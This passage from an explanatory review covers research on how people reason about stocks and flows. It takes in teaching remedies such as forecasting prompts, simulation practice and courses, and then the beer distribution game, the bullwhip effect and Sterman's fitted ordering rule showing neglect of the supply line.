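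That link could have other causes, such as differences in general ability. But the researchers also asked some participants to look at visual displays as a whole and others to look at their details. Those who had looked at the whole were more likely to solve the department store task afterwards. The displays had nothing to do with stocks and flows, so the exercise can't have taught anyone how a stock accumulates. The people it helped must already have known enough to solve the problem.

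A larger study makes this explanation less convincing. Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 957 people online and made 18 versions of the graph, which varied where the lines crossed, which of the two areas between them was larger, and by how much. Participants first said which area was larger in each version, and about 98 percent of these judgments were correct. They then answered the usual four questions about one of the graphs. Only 18 percent found when the store was fullest, and 13 percent found when it was emptiest.

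None of the changes to the graph affected these scores, and people who were better at judging the areas did no better on the questions about the stock. So people can judge the areas correctly without realizing how they relate to the number of people in the store. Of those who didn't correctly identify the minute when the store was fullest, 38 percent chose the minute with the largest net inflow, and a third said the answer couldn't be determined.

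The participants earned only 50 cents, which may have limited their effort, but more than 90 percent read the flows correctly. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that differences in education may partly explain why people recruited online score lower than university students. They also cite a study by Qi and Gonzalez that links mathematical knowledge to understanding stocks and flows. Mathematical knowledge is not enough, though, since all the MIT students had taken calculus.

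*Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking* describes pictures modified to show each flow as an amount per unit of time, so that people can see it as a small stock. Participants solved problems with a tub, a bus and a line graph, and those who saw the modified pictures did better. The result doesn't settle the dispute, because a picture that does part of the conversion from flow to stock could help people who lack the concept as well as people who have it.

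### Running a stock

A person who can't answer questions about a graph might still manage a real stock well, or the reverse. Strohhecker describes people's performance at managing stocks as lamentable and notes that some researchers attribute it to a poor understanding of accumulation. If they are right, people who understand accumulation better should manage stocks better. Even if they do, their understanding might not be the cause, because intelligence or some knowledge of economics could improve both.

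Fischer, Degen and Funke give two reasons why people who understand a simple stock might still fail to control a simulated system. The system may contain too many interacting variables to keep track of, or people may not know what action to take. A good score on a problem about a piggy bank is therefore weak evidence of how well someone would run a warehouse.

The critics have shown that most people can tell which way a stock is moving when asked directly, so their results don't support the broad claim that people cannot understand accumulation. But Cronin and colleagues have shown that many people fail to work out the direction when they need it to answer another question. A manager with a chart of weekly deliveries and sales is in much the same position, because nothing in the chart prompts the manager to check whether the warehouse is filling up.

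## Teaching and displays that improve stock-flow reasoning

Someone could try to help that manager notice a warehouse filling up by adding a question to the weekly report, providing a practice simulation, or paying for a course. Researchers have tested versions of all three. Putting a problem into words or redrawing its pictures can also raise scores, but most charts at work don't come with that kind of help.

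A remedy can easily be overrated, because people usually do better on a problem they have just practised. Those who fund the remedy probably want people to solve problems that look different, and to still be able to months later. Several experiments have tested people on a new problem, but very few have retested them after a delay.

### A question before the decision

The easiest remedy is to ask people a question just before they decide. Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024), in *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, tested this online with 545 people, nearly all of them students or graduates. Some read about two countries that had each vaccinated 2 million of their 10 million people in 20 weeks, and had to say which would reach 75 percent first. Two graphs showed each country's running total of people vaccinated. In one pair, one line rose steadily while the other rose quickly at first and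 then flattened. The country with the steady line would reach 75 percent first, because by week 20 it was vaccinating about twice as many people a week as the other.

Before choosing a country, one group used a slider to forecast each country's total at week 25, and another read off the totals at week 19. A third group chose without doing either task. On this pair of graphs, 84 percent of the forecasters chose the right country, compared with 52 percent of the third group. Reading off a value also made people look closely at the graphs, but it didn't reliably improve their choices.

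Forecasting probably helped because it made people think about how fast the totals were growing, and the decision depended on that rate. When asked to explain their choice, 63 percent of the forecasters mentioned the rate of increase, compared with 46 percent of people who had no preliminary question. But the forecasts were often poor. In one group, fewer than half the forecasts for an accelerating line fell in the correct quarter of the slider.

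The 84 percent was the best result in the experiment. For other participants, who saw lines of the same shapes in a story about music videos, the gain from forecasting was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. Neither story had an outflow, so nobody had to work out whether a total was rising or falling. Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu also didn't check whether the forecasters did better on a later decision without the slider. The forecast is therefore best seen as a prompt for a particular decision.

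### A simulation next to the problem

People can also try out an answer before committing to it. In *Experience in a Climate Microworld*, Kumar and Dutt (2018) used a microworld, a simplified computer simulation that a person can control. The user enters the amounts of carbon dioxide emitted and absorbed, and the program shows the resulting concentration as the level in a tank.

In one experiment, 60 science and engineering students at the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi saw a future path for the concentration and drew emissions and absorption to produce it. Half could run the simulation as often as they liked while they worked. The other half played Tetris for a similar length of time and then drew without help. Of the students without the simulation, 90 percent drew flows that broke the rules of accumulation, compared with 43 percent of those who had it. Sixty percent of the students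 without the simulation gave emissions the same shape as the concentration, compared with 30 percent of those who had it.

These students could use the simulation during the test, so we can't tell from the result whether they learned anything. That hardly matters to someone who can keep the program open while working. It is more worrying that 43 percent still answered incorrectly when the simulation could have shown them their error. They ran it only three times on average.

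### Practice in a simulation

Kumar and Dutt also ran an experiment to test whether practice in the simulation still helps people after they stop using it. They had 100 students either practise for two rounds or play Tetris, and then draw flows on paper. Each practice round covered 100 years or another period, with a decision every five years.

Some students practised with glucose in the blood and the temperature of a room. They were then tested on the room and on a new story about the climate. Others practised with two rising paths of carbon dioxide, followed by a test on one of those paths and on a new, falling one. These are the percentages who broke the rules of accumulation, with 25 students in each group:

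| Test problem | After practice | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature (practised) | 20% | 92% |
| Climate (new story) | 24% | 88% |
| Rising concentration (practised) | 48% | 84% |
| Falling concentration (new path) | 40% | 76% |

The students did about as well on the new problems as on the practised ones. In the climate story, they could have remembered which flows had worked, because only the labels had changed from the practice curve. Memory is a less likely explanation for the falling path, since flows that raise a concentration won't lower it. This is good evidence that practice can help with a new problem, at least one that comes immediately afterwards and requires the same kind of drawing. Kumar and Dutt did not test the students again later.

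One round of practice helped very little. In an experiment with 90 students, 83 percent broke the rules on the falling path after one round, compared with 90 percent after playing Tetris, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Practising on a more complicated curve didn't help either. The students who had two rounds also worked on two different problems, so it isn't clear whether people need more time or more variety.

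Longer practice can make people better at running the simulation itself. Gonzalez and Dutt's *Learning to Control a Dynamic Task* describes a program called Dynamic Stocks and Flows, in which the player tries to keep a tank at 4 gallons for 100 periods. Water flows in at a rate the player doesn't control, and the player can add or remove water in each period.

For some players the uncontrolled inflow rose steadily from about 2 to 10 gallons a period, and for others it fell from 10 to about 2. Both groups received 604 gallons in total, and both got closer to the target over time. But the average level was 4.3 gallons with the rising inflow and 5.9 with the falling one. The falling inflow may have been harder partly because the largest amounts came at the start, before players had practiced. In a second experiment with curved inflows, the difference in water level disappeared in the last 50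 periods.

Gonzalez and Dutt observed that players eventually realized they only had to remove water to offset the inflow, which is the right policy for this tank. But a player could learn to remove roughly what came in last time and still be unable to say when a department store is fullest. The experiments didn't test players on a different problem afterwards, so they can't rule this out.

### Short exercises on paper

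A teacher may have only part of a lesson, which is too little time to build a simulation. Phuah's *Can people learn behaviours of stock and flow* compared two exercises that fit into less than an hour. Undergraduates at the University of Bergen graphed the number of people in a supermarket, working from graphs of people entering and leaving. They then did one of the exercises or neither, and drew three more graphs.

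One exercise built on people's ability to keep a running total. In one example, a supermarket starts with 20 people, three leave every minute, and 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 enter in successive minutes. Students calculated the totals (24, 27, 29, 30 and 30) and plotted them. Anyone whose earlier drawing disagreed with the calculation then had to explain in writing why the number should rise and why the rise should slow. Phuah hoped that seeing this contradiction would help students work out the rule for themselves.

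In the other exercise, students worked through the drawing step by step. They said which flow was larger, then whether the number of people would rise or fall, and then whether it would change at a growing, shrinking or constant rate. After each drawing, an experimenter told them whether it was right and corrected any errors.

| Exercise | Students | Average score before | Average score after | Students who improved |
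|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 17% | 25% | 31% |
| Running total | 16 | 21% | 46% | 44% |
| Step-by-step drawing | 14 | 19% | 69% | 71% |

Students who drew step by step clearly did better than those who did no exercise. The overall gain from the running total could be due to chance, but with 16 students in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Some students also left the written explanations blank, so they skipped the part meant to teach them.

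Even after the step-by-step exercise, only 43 percent of the students correctly drew the hardest graph, in which the inflow climbs toward a constant outflow. The final graphs were upside-down versions of the first ones, and the students drew both sets in the same session. Phuah points out that the experiment therefore didn't test whether the skill lasts or extends to less similar problems.

Comparing two problems might help people look past the details of each story. In *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, Gonzalez and Wong (2011) gave people one problem about a water tank and one about a bank account. People drew the stocks, wrote down what the two problems had in common, and then answered the usual questions about the department store. Although the instructions stated when each stock rose, fell and peaked, 38 percent of the 63 people in the first experiment drew neither stock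 correctly.

For about half of these people, the levels in the tank and the account followed the same pattern as the number of people in the store, rising at first and then falling below the starting level. In this group, 66 percent correctly identified when the store was fullest, compared with 42 percent of people whose examples followed a different pattern. But the advantage appeared only when the graphs also looked like the store's graph, with the same number of periods and similar values. When the graphs looked different, 50 and 46 percent answered correctly. Gonzalez and Wong acknowledge that people may simply have benefited from practising almost the same problem.

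In a second experiment with 83 people, the two examples could also differ from each other. Overall, it made almost no difference whether the examples behaved like the store (64 percent correct) or not (61 percent). Examples that behaved like the store seemed to help people who had drawn both stocks wrongly. Of those people, 8 out of 12 given such examples found the minute when the store was fullest, compared with 3 out of 13 given other examples. Among people who had drawn at least one stock correctly, those given examples that behaved like the store did worse (63 percent correct) than those given other examples (79 percent).

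The groups were small, so the method should be tested again before anyone builds a lesson around it. Neither experiment included people who answered the store questions without comparing anything first, and neither retested participants later.

### Courses

*Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?* (Sterman, 2009) gives three reasons to doubt that a system dynamics course will work, even though it teaches what the test measures. Students who had taken calculus did poorly, people often fail to apply what they learned in one field to another, and many errors about probability persist after courses in statistics.

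Sterman tested students in a half-term introductory course at MIT with eleven 80-minute sessions. Two sessions focused on stocks and flows, and students also read textbook chapters and did an assignment on the subject. On the first day, they answered the department store questions. In the ninth session, they did the drawing version instead, so they couldn't rely on remembering their earlier answers. Sterman gave this second test a week after the assignment was due so that students would be less likely to guess what it was about.

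Sterman compared the trained students' drawings with those that Cronin and colleagues had collected from the previous year's class before any teaching. According to Phuah, 25 percent of the drawings were wrong after the course, compared with 46 percent of those by the untrained students. A minority of the trained students still used the correlation heuristic. The two classes had similar backgrounds, but Sterman did not randomly assign students to them.

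In *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?*, Choudhary, Rao and Dutt (2023) studied 90 students at the institute in Mandi who had applied for a course on modelling social systems. A computer randomly admitted 45 of them, and the others served as the control group. Over five months, the admitted students had 42 hours of teaching, including lectures, numerical problems, projects and sessions in which they built their own simulations.

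At the start, only 18 percent of the admitted students and 20 percent of the control group could say when the department store was fullest. Both groups later drew the stock for eight pairs of flows, four halfway through the course and four at the end. Halfway through, the admitted students got 48 percent of the drawings right and the control group got 31 percent. At the end, the admitted students got 79 percent right and the control group 23 percent. The final problems were meant to be harder, and the control group did worse on them, so the growing gap is probably a real effect of the teaching.

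Because students were admitted at random, this is the strongest evidence that a course helps. But the control group had no alternative course, so the comparison can't show which part of the 42 hours helped. More of the admitted students had learned the correct method, but their wrong answers on the last three problems were about as likely as the control group's to come from the shortcut of copying the shape of a flow.

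An older study is less encouraging about other kinds of problems. Pala and Vennix, as summarized by Phuah, tested students before and after a 13-week course. The share who knew when the department store was fullest rose from 38 to 60 percent, but the average score on a manufacturing task fell from 81 to 73 percent. On a climate task, the students got slightly better at predicting carbon dioxide and worse at predicting temperature. Sterman adds that the students took the same tests twice, so even the department store gain may partly reflect memory.

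### Whether the gains last

In one of the few delayed tests, Kainz and Ossimitz gave students a 90-minute introduction to stocks and flows and tested them four weeks later. The average score on a bathtub problem rose from 36 to 54 percent. However, only 64 of the 94 students took the second test, and Sterman warns that those who expected to do badly may have stayed away. The study therefore can't establish that the course produced a lasting gain.

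O'Neill, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?*, found the same gap in the wider literature. They reviewed 32 studies from 2010 to 2024 of people who built or used such models, and noted how each study measured learning. Some studies used more than one measure:

| What researchers measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about how a system behaves, such as stock-flow problems | 13 |
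| Diagrams of how people think the system works | 13 |
| Decisions in a simulation or similar task | 8 |
| Agreement or shared understanding within a group | 5 |

Most studies measured learning within minutes or hours. All eight that scored decisions were laboratory experiments, so none of them showed that people made better decisions at work. An earlier review that O'Neill and colleagues cite concluded that understanding and performance in a simulation don't predict each other. One person coded all the studies in the 2026 review, so another reader might have classified some differently.

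The diagrams in the table are often causal loop diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which others and can form loops. Researchers compare a learner's diagram with an expert's, checking for missing variables, loops and delays. O'Neill and colleagues note that different ways of scoring the same diagrams can give conflicting results.

Teachers also use these diagrams to explain systems, but the assumption that they improve understanding is largely untested. They seem particularly poor for teaching accumulation because, as Gonzalez and Wong point out, they don't distinguish clearly between stocks and flows. An arrow from deposits to a bank balance looks just like an arrow from price to demand, although only the first shows a flow filling a stock.

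### Choosing a remedy

For a one-off decision, the best approach is to put the known flows in a spreadsheet or simple simulation and try several options before choosing. Someone without time for that can at least forecast the stock at the date that matters, though the evidence that this helps is weaker, especially when there is an outflow.

For a repeated job, practice in a simulation is a better choice. The practice should include at least two different problems, since one round on one problem had almost no effect, and the simulation should stay available once the job begins. In a supply chain, another option is to share information about inventories, though this lets people see more without changing how they reason.

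A course makes sense for people who will deal with many kinds of stocks. Step-by-step drawing with immediate correction is the best-supported short exercise, and an instructor can repeat it over several weeks with different stories. The instructor could also give students an unfamiliar problem a few months after the last class. This would take little effort and would test whether the learning lasts and carries over to new problems, which most of these studies did not show.

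## Ordering when deliveries are delayed: the beer distribution game

In most of the problems so far, people are given the flows and have to work out what happens to the stock. A manager also has to choose the inflow, usually by ordering goods that take weeks to arrive. The best-known test of how people handle this is the beer distribution game, which grew out of Forrester's work on the General Electric plants. Martinez-Moyano estimates in *History of the Beer Game* (2024) that hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, have played it.

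### How to play

The players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory manager, who sit in that order along a board. Chips stand for cases of beer. Customers buy from the retailer, and each player orders from the next one along, up to the factory, which can brew any amount. Between each pair of neighbours, the board has two boxes for beer moving towards the customer and two for order slips moving the other way. The factory has two more boxes for beer that is still brewing.

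At the start, each player has 12 cases in inventory, every shipping and brewing box holds four cases, and every order slip reads four. Customers want four cases a week, so nothing changes as long as everyone orders four. Each week, all the players do the following:

1. Take the beer from the nearest shipping box into inventory, and move the beer behind it up one box.
2. Read the incoming order and ship that amount, plus anything still owed from earlier weeks. If there isn't enough beer, ship what there is and owe the rest.
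3. Write down the inventory or the backlog (the number of cases owed).
4. Move the order slips one box toward the supplier. The factory starts brewing what it requested last week.
5. Decide how much to order, write it on a slip, and place the slip face down.

Each case in inventory costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed costs $1.00. Everyone puts $1 into a pot, and the team with the lowest total cost wins it. Players may not talk to each other, but they can look along the board and count the chips. Each week the retailer turns over a card showing customer demand and discards it face down, so no other player sees it.

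For the first few weeks everyone orders four cases while they learn the steps. In week 5 the customers' orders rise from four cases to eight and stay there for the rest of the game. The players don't know this will happen, or that it will happen only once. The leader says the game will last 50 weeks but stops it after about 36, so that nobody changes their orders because the end is near. A session takes three to four hours, including the discussion afterwards. MIT Sloan also has an online version for groups of four to four hundred or more.

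Sterman points out that the rules leave out several ordinary business reasons for ordering too much. There are no bulk discounts, prices never change, and no player competes with another customer for the same supplier's beer.

### What the delay does to the retailer

Suppose the retailer notices the change at once and orders eight cases at the end of week 5. The order slip moves along in week 6, and the wholesaler reads it and ships the beer in week 7. The beer moves up one box in week 8 and arrives in week 9. The retailer waits four weeks, or longer if the wholesaler has run out. The factory waits only three weeks because it doesn't have to send its order to anyone.

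If the retailer orders eight cases every week from then on, this is what happens:

| Week | Cases arriving | Cases customers want | Inventory at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 owed |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 4 owed |

The retailer did nothing wrong but still owes four cases, and will keep owing them until it places an order for more than eight. Ordering four extra cases once would clear the backlog. The wholesaler has to fill that larger order while running short in the same way, so it has reason to order slightly more still. Some growth in orders along the chain is therefore unavoidable, even if everyone plays well.

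People working on paper often miss that production must exceed orders for a while to refill inventory after a delay. Sterman describes an exercise in which a factory's orders rise by 10 percent and its production can't respond for four weeks. Only 44 percent of 225 MIT graduate students drew production later rising above orders. Most of the students drew too little extra production, whereas people playing the beer game order far too much.

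### Ten times the benchmark

Sterman collected records of 48 games over four years and published the results in 1989. The players were students at MIT's management school and business executives. They kept their own records by hand, so Sterman checked the records with a computer model of the game and discarded any game with more than small, brief errors. This left 11 games with 44 players.

To judge how well they did, Sterman needed to know what good play would cost. The game has too many interacting quantities for anyone to calculate the best possible play, so Sterman had a computer play all four positions using a simple ordering rule. The rule had four adjustable numbers and used only information that the players also had. The computer tried many combinations of these numbers, and the cheapest one became the benchmark:

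| Position | Average cost | Benchmark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $383 | $46 | 8 |
| Wholesaler | $635 | $50 | 13 |
| Distributor | $630 | $54 | 12 |
| Factory | $380 | $54 | 7 |
| Whole team | $2,028 | $204 | 10 |

A better rule might cost less than $204, in which case the players were even further from the best possible result. But some of the gap between the players and the computer probably comes from hindsight. Sterman chose the four numbers by running the game with its actual customer demand, whereas the players could not know that demand would double once and then hold steady.

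Some of the extra cost may also come from holding too much beer. A team that kept 12 cases in every inventory for 36 weeks would pay $864, about four times the benchmark. The players paid more than twice that, so aiming for too much inventory can't be the whole explanation.

Discarding 37 of the 48 games could have distorted the average cost. Sterman found that games with the highest costs and largest swings were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the remaining teams were probably a little better than usual. If so, the average across all 48 games was more than ten times the benchmark.

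### One large swing

The games followed a similar course. The retailer's inventory fell first, followed by the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's. Players ordered more as their inventories shrank, but most ran out anyway. The largest backlog averaged 35 cases and usually came between weeks 20 and 25. As the beer they had ordered kept arriving, inventories climbed to an average peak of 40 cases between weeks 25 and 30, and players cut their orders, often to zero for weeks at a time.

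Sterman puts the average period of this oscillation at 21 weeks, so a 36-week game has room for only one full swing and part of another. The customers' orders didn't oscillate at all. These are the averages for each position:

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
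| Week of largest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Largest backlog (cases) | | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Largest inventory (cases) | | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |

The variance of orders, which measures how widely they spread around their average, was 5.5 times as high at the factory as at the retailer. Researchers call this increase in variance from the customer to the factory the bullwhip effect. Customers raised their weekly orders by four cases, and by the time the change reached the factory, its orders had risen by 28.

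The peaks also tended to come later toward the factory end of the chain, though not at every step. Retailers and wholesalers peaked in the same week on average, and factories peaked slightly before distributors. Sterman suggests that players may have looked at their neighbours' inventories and acted before the orders reached them.

The wholesalers and distributors had the highest costs. Retailers faced steady demand, and factories could correct a shortage faster because their delay was shorter and never varied. Wholesalers and distributors had neither advantage. Their suppliers could run out of beer, which made deliveries take longer just when wholesalers and distributors were ordering the most.

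Industry shows a similar pattern. Sterman compared US production figures from 1947 to 1987 and found that the output of materials typically differed from its long-term trend by about 10 percent, compared with 6 percent for consumer goods. But real firms, unlike the players, deal with discounts, changing prices and competitors, so this resemblance doesn't show that their managers make the same mistakes.

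### Ranchers and students

In *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students*, Turner, Goodman and colleagues (2020) analysed a larger collection of game records from two agriculture programmes in the United States, where the same instructor ran the game for ten years with more than 270 players. Most of the teams were farm, ranch and conservation managers in Texas (average age 46). The rest were mainly honours students in South Dakota (average age 24).

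The researchers ran each team's written orders through a computer model of the game to calculate costs without the players' arithmetic errors. They then dropped 20 of the 64 teams because the players' own totals didn't match the model's.

The remaining 44 teams paid $4,802 on average, nearly 24 times Sterman's benchmark and more than twice what Sterman's players paid. Factory orders peaked at about 60 cases a week. The average hides large differences, though:

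| Teams, ranked by cost | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Best quarter | $1,410 |
| Second quarter | $2,637 |
| Third quarter | $5,017 |
| Worst quarter | $10,143 |

Even the best quarter spent about seven times the benchmark. Turner and colleagues think Sterman's players look better because the 11 games that passed the checks came mostly from the best teams. Sterman considered this bias slight, and the two groups of players differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their costs to show who is right.

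The managers' teams paid $4,988 on average and the students' teams $3,623, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The managers showed no clear advantage, though ranchers might be expected to be good at this game because changing the supply of beef takes about three years. The analysis included only six student teams, so it could have missed a real advantage for either group.

The groups did differ late in the game. Once their inventories had recovered, the students at the factory cut their orders to about five cases a week, while the managers kept ordering about 14. Turner and colleagues connect this to psychological research in which older people are slower to abandon a strategy that has worked. Age may explain the difference, but one or two unusual teams could also have shifted the students' average considerably, because players respond to their teammates' orders.

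### Blaming the customers

After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what the customers had ordered each week. Most drew a wave that started at four cases, rose to a peak of 12 to 40, and then fell to between 0 and 12. Distributors and factory managers tended to draw the biggest waves. Only a few players thought that demand had been roughly constant, and some players refused to believe it when they saw the cards.

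The players were frustrated, and many said they had felt helpless. They explained that the customers had wanted more and more beer and then stopped buying just as it arrived. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the trouble. Sterman describes this as the usual reaction but doesn't say how many players gave each answer.

A factory manager can reasonably guess that customer demand rose and fell in a wave, because the only orders they see come from the distributor, and those did surge and collapse. They wrongly assume that the distributor was passing on what customers wanted, when the players in between had created most of the surge. The factory manager's own orders may have contributed too, because when the factory runs out of beer, the distributor has to wait and has a reason to order more.

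Players who think that customers caused the swing will want to predict demand better next time, and many told Sterman that they needed better forecasts. But the retailers saw the customers' orders every week, and they still ordered as many as 15 cases at their peak, and their costs were eight times the benchmark. This isn't a perfect test of the value of a good forecast, because the retailers couldn't be sure that demand would stay at eight cases and their suppliers often delivered late. Still, Martinez-Moyano notes that the swings also appear when players have complete information about customer demand.

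In the version of the benchmark with the lowest costs, the computer's forecast stayed at four cases a week long after customers had begun to order eight. It still did well because it compared the beer it had, including everything on order, with a fixed target and ordered the difference. That target had been chosen with hindsight to suit a demand of eight cases. But even a player who forecasts demand perfectly will order too much if they forget the beer already on its way.

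Game leaders try to correct the belief in the discussion. Under the usual instructions, which Martinez-Moyano summarizes, they hang up every team's graphs side by side and ask what the graphs have in common. When different people in the same positions produce nearly the same curves, players find it harder to blame the customers or an incompetent teammate. Peter Senge, who wrote an early guide to this discussion, warns that players may then conclude, just as conveniently, that the result wasn't their fault because the structure of the game produced it.

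## Why players order too much: the forgotten supply line

The records of a beer game show each player's stock, the orders that came in and the orders the player placed, but not whether the player was thinking about the beer already on its way. Sterman therefore wrote an ordering rule in which that beer can count fully, partly or not at all, and looked for the version that best matched each player's orders.

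### The ordering rule

The rule begins with replacement. A wholesaler who expects the retailer to order eight cases next week has to order eight to keep the stock from shrinking. Call this expected demand L. Players don't know next week's order, so the rule assumes that they move their forecast part of the way toward the latest order they received:

new forecast = θ × latest order + (1 − θ) × old forecast

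A player with θ = 0.5 who had forecast four cases and then received an order for eight would now forecast six.

The player then corrects for the stock by adding a share α of the gap S* − S to each week's order, where S* is the stock the player wants and S is the current stock. With α = 0.5, a player who wants 12 cases and has 4 adds 4 to the order. Cases owed to customers count as negative stock.

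The player may also want a certain amount of beer on order, SL*, and correct for any difference from the actual supply line, SL. This correction works in the same way but is usually weaker, so the rule multiplies α by another number, β. Since nobody can order less than nothing, the whole rule is

O = max(0, L + α(S* − S) + αβ(SL* − SL))

The records don't contain S* or SL*. Sterman treated both as constants and combined them into a single target, S′ = S* + βSL*, which gives the form that researchers usually fit to the data:

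O = max(0, L + α(S′ − S − βSL))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| O | Cases the player orders this week |
| L | Cases the player expects the customer to order next week |
| S | Cases in stock, minus cases owed |
| SL | Cases ordered but not yet received, including any the supplier owes |
| S′ | Target for the stock plus the counted part of the supply line |
| α | Share of the gap the player orders each week |
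| β | Share of the supply line the player takes into account |

A player with a β of 1 counts a case on order as much as a case on the shelf, while a player with a β of 0 ignores an order until the beer arrives. The average player in Sterman's games had α = 0.26, β = 0.34 and S′ = 17. With five cases in stock, 20 on order and an expected demand of eight, that player would order 8 + 0.26 × (17 − 5 − 0.34 × 20), or about nine cases.

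### A shortage of 12 cases

Suppose a player is 12 cases below target, every order takes three weeks to arrive, and α is 1, so the player tries to close the whole gap every week. This table shows only what the player orders on top of replacement:

| Week | Shortage | Extra order if β = 1 | Extra order if β = 0.34 | Extra order if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 7.9 | 12 |
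| 3 | 12 | 0 | 5.2 | 12 |
| Total | | 12 | 25.1 | 36 |

The shortage stays at 12 for all three weeks because nothing has arrived yet. A player with β = 1 sees in week 2 that 12 extra cases are already coming and orders no more. With β = 0.34, the player counts those 12 cases as about four and orders another eight. In week 3 the player counts the 20 cases on order as about seven and orders five more. With β = 0, the player orders 12 extra cases every week.

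In week 4 the first 12 cases arrive and end the shortage, but the player with β = 0 still has 24 extra cases on the way. If customers want 8 cases a week, this player's stock rises to 24 above target and the player orders nothing for five weeks. By then the supply line is nearly empty, which the player also fails to notice, and in week 12 the stock is 16 cases below target.

These swings also depend on α. A player with β = 0 and α = 0.35 ends up with a surplus of fewer than five cases, because repeating small orders does less damage. With Sterman's average values of α and β, the surplus is about half a case, so an average player with a reliable supplier would do reasonably well.

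In the game, however, deliveries slow down when a supplier runs out, and each player passes an enlarged order to the next. Sterman simulated a game in which all four players used the average values, with a little randomness added to their orders. He placed its graphs among those of four real games and challenged readers to pick out the simulation.

### How well the rule fits

A computer estimated θ, α, β and S′ for each of the 44 players by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the smallest squared differences between the rule's orders and the player's. On average, the fitted rule accounted for 71 percent of the variation in a player's orders (the mean R²), and its typical error was about three cases a week. R² ranged from 10 to 98 percent and was below 50 percent for six players.

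Sterman also simulated the eleven games with each player's own fitted values. The simulated costs accounted for 40 percent of the variation in the actual costs, so the rule fit players' orders better than it predicted their costs. Average costs were about 5 percent lower in the simulations, because real players changed their orders from week to week in ways that didn't help them.

*A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017), which describes a computer program that learns to play, argues that people tend not to follow any ordering policy. That may be true of the few players whose orders the rule fits badly, but it is hard to reconcile with how well the rule fits most of the others. Many players also object to Sterman's result, saying that they considered far more information than three numbers and that no simple formula could capture their reasoning. But a formula can match people's orders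 without describing their reasoning, so both the players and Sterman could be right.

### What the estimates showed

Beta averaged 0.34. Only five of the 44 players took more than two-thirds of the supply line into account, and only 11 took more than half. For nine players the best estimate was exactly zero. Another four had an α of zero, which means they didn't respond to gaps at all, so β has no meaning for them.

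The estimates also show roughly how much beer players wanted to keep in stock. Because S′ equals S* + βSL*, comparing players with different values of β separates the desired stock, S*, from the desired supply line, SL*. The desired stock was about 13.9 cases, close to the 12 that everyone had at the start. Sterman concludes that players had no way to calculate the best stock and anchored on the amount they were given.

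The desired supply line came out at 8.4 cases. A player who waits four weeks for deliveries needs 16 cases on order to receive four a week, and 32 to receive eight. So players seem to have underestimated the delay as well as paying too little attention to the beer on order.

The evidence on these targets is much weaker than the evidence on β. The comparison accounted for only 9 percent of the differences in S′ between players. A stock of about 12 cases could also be a sensible precaution, since running out costs twice as much as holding beer.

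A later experiment casts more doubt on the idea that players anchor on their starting stock. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues started some games with 12 cases in each inventory and others with none, and told everyone that customer demand would stay constant. The median S′ was 5.0 cases in the games that started with 12 and 4.4 in the others. Anchoring should have produced a much larger difference, although the estimates for individual players were imprecise.

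### The Grizzly and Suds factories

Two factory managers, from teams called Grizzly and Suds, responded differently to a surge in orders. The Grizzly manager had β = 0 and α = 0.65, so he or she ordered about two-thirds of any shortage each week and ignored what was already brewing. Around week 15, the distributor's orders began rising from four cases to 20. The factory ran out, and its manager ordered two-thirds of the missing beer for three weeks in a row before any of it arrived. The factory's orders reached 50 cases in weeks 18 and 19, and its inventory later peaked at 69 cases. By then the distributor also had too much beer and was ordering only about five cases a week, so the factory couldn't get rid of its surplus.

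The Suds manager had a harder task, because that team's distributor ordered as many as 50 cases a week. But this manager had β = 1.05 and α = 0.35, and began cutting orders before the factory's backlog peaked, because enough beer to clear it was already on the way. The factory's orders rose only 85 percent as much as the distributor's, whereas the Grizzly factory's rose nearly three times as much as its distributor's.

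Sterman attributes the contrast to the supply line, but the Suds manager was also more patient. In the 12-case shortage example, a player who ignores the supply line completely ends up with a surplus of 14 cases if α is 0.65 and fewer than five if it is 0.35. Some of the stability at the Suds factory therefore probably came from the manager's lower α.

### Why people would use such a rule

Players have reasons to use this rule even though it costs teams ten times the benchmark. The same rule produces the benchmark when α and β are both set to 1 and the target is suitable. It is also simple, and a player can use it without understanding the rest of the supply chain. Players eventually correct the mistakes it leads to, because a player who orders too much will later see a surplus and cut back.

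β is probably low because the stock is right in front of the player and directly determines the week's costs, while neither is true of the supply line. The player's record sheet lists the orders placed each week but gives no running total of the beer that hasn't arrived. To get it, the player must add up the orders and subtract the deliveries, the kind of problem that many people get wrong on the department store task. The difficulty of tracking the total can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sterman reports that people often ignored the supply line even in experiments that displayed it prominently.

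He suggests that people have to learn to allow for delays, and that childhood teaches them the opposite. His two-year-old son would ask for juice repeatedly while watching him fill the cup. The boy got only one cup however many times he asked, because his father kept track of the supply line for him. In the beer game, by contrast, the supplier fills every order, including repeated ones.

### What a low β can mean

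β measures only how much a player's orders fall when the supply line grows, so an estimate of 0.34 does not show that players forget two-thirds of the beer they have ordered. Sterman says it is not credible that individual managers forget they have goods on order. He thinks the problem in real markets is that each firm knows little about what its competitors have ordered or started building.

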